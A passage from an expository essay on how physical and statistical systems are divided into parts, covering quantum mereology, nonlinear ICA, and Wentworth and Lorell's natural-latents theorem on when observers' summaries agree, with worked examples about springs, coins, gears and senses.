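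Other researchers continue to look for structure in the spectrum. *Causality from the spectrum* (Kushwaha, Loizeau and colleagues, 2026) extends the search from subsystems to causal order, which an ordinary Hamiltonian description takes as given.

### Parts that behave classically

Mereology is the study of parts and wholes, and physicists use the term "quantum mereology" for attempts to derive subsystems from more basic ingredients. In the 2021 paper *Quantum Mereology*, Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh propose that the best division into a system and its environment is the one in which the system behaves most classically. They require the system's pointer states to become entangled with the environment only slowly and to stay concentrated around a definite trajectory. They combine these requirements into a single quantity and look for the division that minimises it.

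In a quantum version of the two springs, the normal modes meet both requirements perfectly. They don't interact, so they never become entangled if they start out unentangled, and each is a simple oscillator, which has states that swing back and forth without spreading. The positions, however, become entangled through the middle spring. A criterion designed to find classical objects would therefore reject the two masses, the objects anyone looking at the apparatus would name.

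This case is unusually simple, because ordinary objects have no exactly independent modes and they interact with air and light. Light scatters from a mass where the mass is, so it records positions. If the model includes the light, its interactions can make positions the more robust description. But to include the light, we have to decide how much of the surroundings belongs to the system under study.

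More than one division may also satisfy the criterion. *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds* (Adil, Rudolph and colleagues, 2024) fixes one Hamiltonian and searches systematically for divisions whose subsystems behave almost classically, allowing for more than one. Stoica regards this as a partial rediscovery of an ambiguity he had already described, in which one state contains several equally good classical worlds. In any case, his symmetry argument applies to criteria that depend only on the Hamiltonian, because any division carried forward in time satisfies them exactly as well as the original.

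### Recovering independent sources from their history

Statisticians face a similar problem when they try to recover independent sources from mixed signals, such as several people's voices from microphones that each pick up all of them. If the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, data from single moments aren't enough to recover the sources. The Rosenblatt transformation is one of infinitely many ways to obtain independent variables from the signals, and most of these have nothing to do with the original sources.

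The order of the data in time provides more information. Suppose someone who doesn't know about the modes records the positions of both masses on the springs, then correlates each position with both positions half a fast period later. The left position has a correlation of 0.66 with its own later value and 0.76 with the later value of the right position.

Next, they look for combinations of the positions that are uncorrelated both at the same moment and across the delay. Over half a fast period, the covariance of the mode u with its earlier value is cos(π/√19), or 0.75, times its variance. For the mode v, the factor is −1. If u and v are mixed into two new variables that are uncorrelated at the same moment, the covariance between one variable and the earlier value of the other is proportional to the difference between these factors, 1.75, and is zero only when the new variables are the modes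 themselves. The data therefore determine u and v, apart from their scale and order, as long as the two factors differ.

This condition fails when we remove the middle spring. The two frequencies are then equal, so the factors are equal at every delay and we can't use the record to distinguish the positions from u and v. Soulas and colleagues similarly require all the energy levels to be different, since a symmetry between equal levels would leave several descriptions that fit equally well.

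Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka extended the idea to nonlinear mixtures in *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (2017). ICA, or independent component analysis, is the standard name for this kind of problem. Hyvärinen and Morioka assume that the sources are independent of one another, that the mixing is smooth and invertible, and that each source depends on its own past strongly enough and in a non-Gaussian way. Under these conditions, one can recover every source up to an invertible function of that source alone. Such a function only relabels the values within a part.

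Their method trains a neural network to tell real pairs of consecutive observations from pairs in which the second observation comes from a random time. To do this well, the network has to represent how each source depends on its past. An earlier method of theirs relies on changes in the sources' variability from one stretch of time to the next.

These results answer the objection from the Rosenblatt transformation for systems that meet the conditions, because a history can determine a division that a single-time distribution can't. But the theorem assumes that independent sources exist. The springs' independent sources are their modes. For most physical objects, whose parts constantly affect one another, there may be no exactly independent sources.

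Independent sources share no information, so for continuous systems, the criterion with the best uniqueness theorem leads to a division with no redundant information.

### What a criterion settles

For the two springs, what we ask of the parts determines the amount of shared information.

| Requirement | Divisions that satisfy it | Bits shared in thermal equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A push at one place directly affects only one part | The positions | 1.20 |
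| The parts never influence one another | The modes | 0 |
| The parts are independent at a single moment | The modes, the left position and the residual, and infinitely many others | 0 |
| No interaction involves more than two parts | All of these | 1.20 or 0 |

For a single system, choosing a criterion can thus have the same effect as choosing a division. Someone who wanted the positions to be redundant could choose locality, someone who didn't could choose independence, and both could claim to have used only the equations of motion.

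The choice is much less free when one criterion has to cover every system. A physicist who adopts spatial locality for gears and gases can't then use normal modes to make the redundancy in a pair of springs disappear. Even a short criterion removes much of the freedom. For ten qubits, choosing a division directly means setting 1,048,545 numbers. Requiring the Hamiltonian to have only pair interactions leaves at most 1,023, which correspond to the relative phases of the 1,024 energy states. This holds if some division meets the requirement, the Hamiltonian has no dual descriptions and no two energy levels are equal.

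In the remaining divisions, the same Hamiltonian governs the parts in the same way, but the parts are in different states. Stoica therefore suggests reading *Locality from the Spectrum* as a result about the form of the laws. If a local division exists and has no duals, the dynamics can determine how many parts there are, how large they are and which of them interact. But it can't determine which of the remaining divisions describes what is happening, so it can't determine how many copies of a record exist.

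Something outside the Hamiltonian has to determine the division into parts, such as a fact about which quantities people's instruments respond to. Wentworth includes such a fact by starting with eyes and ears that each respond to one place at a time. This strengthens his argument but makes it depend on observers as well as on the laws of motion.

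## Whether observers who divide a system differently can still agree

If the laws of motion allow several divisions, two careful observers can divide the same system into different parts, but their summaries might still match. Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when one agent's latent is a function of another's, and the proof shows how much of the division the two agents have to share.

### When one latent determines another

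The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models give the same probability to every combination of values of two variables, X₁ and X₂. The models can differ in every other way, including in their latents, Λᴬ and Λᴮ, and in their predictions about anything else.

Suppose Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Alice's latent is strongly redundant, so she can recover it from either variable alone. Then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. If both latents satisfy both conditions, each determines the other.

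Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but for two parts it also follows from a few entropy identities. Whatever Bob's latent leaves uncertain about Alice's consists of an amount that X₂ would resolve and an amount that it wouldn't:

H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) = I(Λᴬ;X₂|Λᴮ) + H(Λᴬ|X₂,Λᴮ).

The last term is at most H(Λᴬ|X₂), Alice's redundancy error for X₂. The mutual information can only grow if we add X₁ to Λᴬ, so it is at most

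I(X₁,Λᴬ;X₂|Λᴮ) = I(X₁;X₂|Λᴮ) + I(Λᴬ;X₂|X₁,Λᴮ).

Here I(X₁;X₂|Λᴮ) is Bob's mediation error, and the remaining term is at most H(Λᴬ|X₁). Altogether,

H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λᴮ) + H(Λᴬ|X₁) + H(Λᴬ|X₂).

If Bob's mediation error is at most ε_med and each of Alice's redundancy errors is at most ε_red, the bound is ε_med + 2ε_red, as in the theorem. When all the errors are zero, Bob's latent determines Alice's exactly. Each error involves only one agent's latent, so the bound holds even though neither agent's model includes the other's latent.

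Wentworth and Lorell invite readers to check that keeping the two redundancy errors separate can improve the bound. In their example of two batches of coin flips, the first batch determines its own median exactly, so the bound falls from 0.12 to 0.058 bits. For someone who knows the bias, the actual uncertainty about the median is about 0.041 bits.

The theorem also has a converse. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially mediates between the two. If Alice's latent has to be a function of every latent Bob might choose, it must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is strong redundancy. A commenter on the paper noted that the converse also requires Alice's latent to mediate, since otherwise a constant would qualify.

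Exact recovery is a strict requirement, since nobody can determine a coin's exact bias from a finite number of flips. Even if Alice only tries to determine which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the bias, 500 flips leave her with about 0.4 bits of uncertainty on average, mostly from biases near the edge of a tenth. An earlier version of the theory allowed latents with some randomness of their own, but its guarantees were weaker. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever such a latent exists, a latent that the parts determine also exists, to within some error. They then found a fatal flaw in the proof and now list the question as open.

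### Two partitions of one system

The theorem assumes a shared division because Alice has to be able to recover her latent from the same two variables, X₁ and X₂, that Bob's latent makes independent. Wentworth and Lorell say that this agreement is crucial, but the two agents don't have to share a complete partition. In a discussion of the paper, they confirmed that sharing any two of the observables is enough. Sharing only one is not enough, because any latent, including a constant, mediates over a single part.

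Their paper doesn't extend the theorem to agents with different partitions, but a partial extension has a short proof. Suppose the finest common coarsening of Alice's and Bob's partitions has at least two parts, and each agent has a strong natural latent over their own partition. Merging parts preserves mediation and strong redundancy, so each latent is still a strong natural latent over the common coarsening. The theorem applies to any two of the merged parts, so each latent is a function of the other. Merging never increases the mediation or redundancy error, so the approximate bound is no worse than it would be if the agents had the same errors over a shared partition.

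If Alice divides a gear into a thousand patches and Bob groups the same patches into four quadrants, the quadrants are a common coarsening of the two divisions. Alice's and Bob's latents must therefore agree, although their counts of total correlation differ.

The argument doesn't work for weak natural latents, because merging can end weak redundancy. In the example of the two coins and the variable that compares them, Alice might treat all three variables as separate parts and use the complete 2-bit state as her weak natural latent. If Bob merges the coins, his strong natural latent is the 1-bit comparison. Alice's latent determines Bob's, but not the other way round, even though Bob's partition is a coarsening of Alice's.

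Many pairs of partitions have no common coarsening except the whole system. Suppose Alice divides a row of twelve gear patches after the third, sixth and ninth patches, and Bob divides it after the fourth and eighth. The two partitions share no boundary, so merging parts until the partitions match leaves only one part, and the theorem doesn't apply to a single part.

However, the proof also works under a weaker condition than a common coarsening. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's whenever two separate groups of Bob's parts each determine Alice's latent. Bob's latent still mediates between the two groups, and Alice's latent is strongly redundant over them, so the theorem applies. In the row of patches, Bob's first part contains Alice's first part, and his last part contains her last, so each determines her latent. Similarly, Alice's first two parts contain Bob's first part, and her last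 two contain his last, so each pair determines his latent. The two latents are therefore functions of each other.

| System | Alice's parts | Bob's parts | Is there a common coarsening with two or more parts? | Do two separate groups of Bob's parts each reveal Alice's latent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gear | A thousand patches | Four quadrants | Yes | Yes |
| Row of twelve patches | Edges after 3, 6 and 9 | Edges after 4 and 8 | No | Yes |
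| Magnet below the critical temperature | Top and bottom, with a gap | Left and right, with a gap | No | Yes |
| Four cells | Two moments | Two places | No | No |

In both the magnet and the four-cell example, each of Alice's parts overlaps each of Bob's. Alice and Bob agree about the magnet because any large chunk of it reveals its overall direction. They disagree about the four cells because neither place reveals the pair of bits that both moments contain, so Alice's latent has 2 bits and Bob's is a constant. With fifty places instead of two, each with its own independent bit, Alice's latent would have 50 bits and Bob's would still be a constant.

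Alice and Bob don't disagree about any fact here. Both know the joint distribution over the cells, so Bob can calculate Alice's latent once she tells him which cells she grouped together. Naming one partition of four cells takes at most 4 bits, and naming one of the 115,975 partitions of ten cells takes at most 17. Wentworth and Lorell mention that agents who communicate have a related task, working out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world, but their theorem doesn't do this for them.

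The test also applies when Bob's parts are recombined variables, because it depends only on what those parts reveal. Suppose Alice uses the positions of a hundred correlated particles and Bob uses Jacobi coordinates. Only Bob's centre of mass carries information about where the object is, so no two separate groups of his variables both reveal Alice's latent. If instead two distant groups of particles share a common displacement, and Bob recombines positions only within each group, both groups still reveal that displacement. Alice's and Bob's latents then agree as closely as the errors allow.

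### Observers who have seen different things

So far, Alice and Bob have described the same variables. But people usually learn a concept from different examples. Two people can share the concept "dog" without having met any of the same dogs.

In this case, the parts are defined by what each observer has seen. Let X₁ be all the dogs Alice has met and X₂ all the dogs Bob has met. Strong redundancy over these two parts means that each person can learn the latent from the dogs they have met, and mediation means that the two sets of dogs share no information beyond the latent. Neither person needs to know how the other would divide the world's dogs into groups. If shoulder heights typically vary by 15 centimetres around the average and each person has met 100 random dogs, their estimates of the average will typically differ by about 2 centimetres.

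To agree, observers need large and typical samples. One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's work described a person who has only seen fir trees, whose concept of a tree would include everything that firs have in common. In the earlier example, there are 5 bits of general facts about trees and 3 bits about each species. Someone who has studied only firs, in many different soils, has an 8-bit latent, while someone who has studied many species has just the 5 general bits. The fir expert knows everything the other person knows about trees in general, but can't tell which 5 of the 8 bits would apply to an acacia.

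*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024) argues that people can communicate only if a word evokes matching mental content in each of them. Because children learn words so quickly, the essay concludes that words must have exponentially fewer possible meanings than there are variables in a person's model of the world.

A critic quoted in a discussion of *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* replies that the set of possible meanings could still be immense if children and adults start with similar expectations about which meanings are likely. A calculation supports this. Five yes-or-no labels have 32 possible combinations, so a child who sees five labelled pictures can settle on at most 32 different concepts for them. "Dog" must be among those 32, but another five pictures could bring to mind another 32 concepts, so the total number of possible meanings is not limited to 32.

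The critic adds that people grow up dependent on others, so they learn from infancy to make themselves understood. If this explains why their expectations match, we can't conclude that a mind with a different upbringing or different senses would arrive at the same concepts. Natural latents could still explain the match, but quick word learning alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* considers how two observers could agree on a category without sharing human biology or upbringing. Both are Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners that consider every computable explanation of their observations and give more weight to shorter ones. One, a customer, points at an unfamiliar drink. The other, a bartender, points at a drawing of the drink on the menu to check, then serves what the customer expected. The essay asks how they can agree on which things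 count as that kind of drink after so little pointing. They form expectations in the same way, and pointing also shows each of them which region of the room the other has in mind.

### When predictions differ slightly

People who have learned from different examples also make slightly different predictions, but the theorem requires identical ones. Suppose Alice and Bob start with the same expectations about a coin, and each sees a different 500 flips. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions for all future flips is about 1.4 bits on average. If they learned 35 independent properties this way, the total divergence would be about 50 bits.

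Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that a small divergence between two agents' predictions does not imply a small difference between their natural latents. They had hoped to prove that it did. In their counterexample, a communication channel receives a random million-bit input, X₁, and produces a million-bit output, X₂. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is random noise, unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

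The divergence is about 50 bits in either direction, because someone who holds either theory would need about 50 bits of evidence to take the other seriously. If Bob compared 60 bits of the output with the input and they all matched, the odds in favour of copying would rise from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one. This is little evidence compared with a million-bit message.

Each agent also has a nearly exact natural latent. Alice uses the input, which mediates exactly. She can recover it from the output unless the output is noise, which is unlikely, so her redundancy error is roughly 2⁻⁵⁰ times a million bits, or about a billionth of a bit. Bob uses a constant, which is exactly redundant and has a mediation error of about the same size. Alice's latent contains a million bits of information, while Bob's contains none. For an n-bit channel and a probability of 2⁻ᵐ, the errors are about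 n × 2⁻ᵐ bits and the divergence is about m bits. The latents can therefore differ by exponentially more than the predictions do.

One reader hoped that an approximate version of the theorem would cover humans and a much more capable AI wherever the AI's predictions were only a little better. The counterexample rules out any general divergence-based bound of that kind. Wentworth and Lorell replied that a version of their theory for Solomonoff inductors is robust to approximation, and suggested there are probably other ways around the problem.

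A different measure of the agents' closeness gives a limited bound. Suppose the probabilities Alice and Bob give to any event differ by at most δ, and Alice's latent has at most 2ⁿ values. Then switching from Alice's distribution to Bob's raises each of her redundancy errors by at most about δn bits, plus a term that is tiny when δ is tiny. If δ is a billionth and n is a million, the increase is at most about a thousandth of a bit, so the theorem still gives a useful guarantee.

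In large systems, agents' predictions are almost never this close. Suppose Alice thinks a coin lands heads 50% of the time and Bob thinks 51%. Over a million flips, the totals they expect differ by 10,000, which is twenty times the typical fluctuation, so Bob is nearly certain that there will be more than 505,000 heads and Alice is nearly certain that there won't. The divergence between their predictions is about 290 bits, nearly six times as large as for the channel. But both consider the flips independent, so they have the same natural latent, a constant. The size of the divergence therefore doesn't determine whether two agents agree on a natural latent.

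Wentworth and Lorell's most developed repair is to choose latents more selectively. Their resampling method gives Bob a latent that is usually random noise but has a tiny chance of containing the message, and gives Alice one that usually contains the message but has a tiny chance of containing noise. The agents still disagree about which values the latent will take, but they agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what they would learn about the input and output from each value.

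They later proved a general bound for resampled latents, which they call mediocre because it grows with the number of variables. They suggest working with only a few variables at a time. Merging many small parts into two large ones would reduce the number of variables, so the choice of partition also affects how much two agents with slightly different predictions can be sure of.

A separate result, in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024), is that if a latent remains natural when the weights in a mixture of distributions change, it is approximately natural over each distribution in the mixture. The motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same property.

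Some commenters doubted that the counterexample shows a flaw. One argued that a small update should sometimes change the latents completely, because a short scientific paper can settle a dispute between two theories of the brain and change how researchers divide it up. Another expected phase changes to produce such jumps, but would prefer them to be rare. Another suggestion was that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent for each theory of the channel and assign each theory a probability.

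Alice and Bob could then translate easily, since both would have the concepts of a copied message and of noise and would disagree only about which applies. This seems the better response for agents who have already thought of both theories. It doesn't help an agent who has never considered the other's theory, and agents who divide the world differently may well not have done so.

### Conventions, senses and purposes

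An observer's summary of a system can depend on arbitrary conventions, the limits of the observer's senses, or what the observer wants to predict. Natural latents were meant mainly to deal with conventions, and the theorem does so for strong natural latents over the same parts. For example, one engineer can describe a gas by temperature and pressure and another by pressure and density, and each can convert the other's description into their own.

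Choosing a partition reintroduces convention, but often with little effect. For example, dividing a gear into patches or quadrants gives the same latent. Agreement is harder when two descriptions fit the same laws equally well, as with the two sets of qubits for the quantum Ising chain. An observer could pick either set arbitrarily, and the choice would change the latent.

An observer's senses are limited because the observer stands in one place and because their instruments respond only to certain things. Redundancy was meant to overcome the limits of place. For example, anyone who sees a typical part of a gas can work out its temperature, wherever they stand.

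The theorem helps less when observers' instruments respond to different things. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a picture of a bike, in which almost any small patch shows the bike's colour. Suppose the bike is equally likely to be any of eight colours, and Bob can't tell red from green. Alice's latent over the patches has 3 bits and Bob's has 2.75. Hers determines his, but he can't recover hers from any number of patches. The theorem doesn't guarantee that he can, because they don't observe the same variables. Wentworth and Lorell also discuss a reader's remark that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't determine.

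Instruments can also impose a partition. Suppose a speaker plays one of eight equally likely notes for a second, and a microphone records the sound in ten tenth-of-a-second slices. Each slice reveals the note, so the slices have a total correlation of 27 bits and the note is a strong natural latent. Another instrument has eight detectors, each of which reports only whether its own note was playing over the whole second. Their total correlation is 1.35 bits, and there is no strong natural latent over them, because a detector that is off doesn't show which of the others is on. The note is still a weak natural latent, because any seven detectors determine it. Wentworth's argument that senses are local in space gives no reason to prefer either instrument, since both can sit in the same spot.

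Natural latents were least meant to remove dependence on an observer's purposes. Wentworth and Lorell expect people to choose differently among the concepts the environment makes available. A person who cares about the temperature of a gas but not its pressure can ignore part of the natural latent, and the full latent still determines what they kept. The theorem no longer guarantees that what they kept determines the full latent, because that direction requires an agent's latent to explain all of the dependence between the parts.

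But the partition often depends on the purpose too, and then the purpose affects which latents are available. Someone predicting one region from another at the same moment should use regions as the parts, and someone predicting the future from the present should use moments. Two people who both use moments may still need to space them differently. Suppose a mountain erodes by a tenth of a millimetre a year and nothing lifts it. A hiker who compares its height at moments eighty years apart finds a difference of 8 millimetres and can treat the height as fixed. A geologist who compares moments ten million years apart finds a difference of a kilometre. The two can agree on every measurement and prediction, and the height would still belong in the hiker's summary but not in the geologist's.
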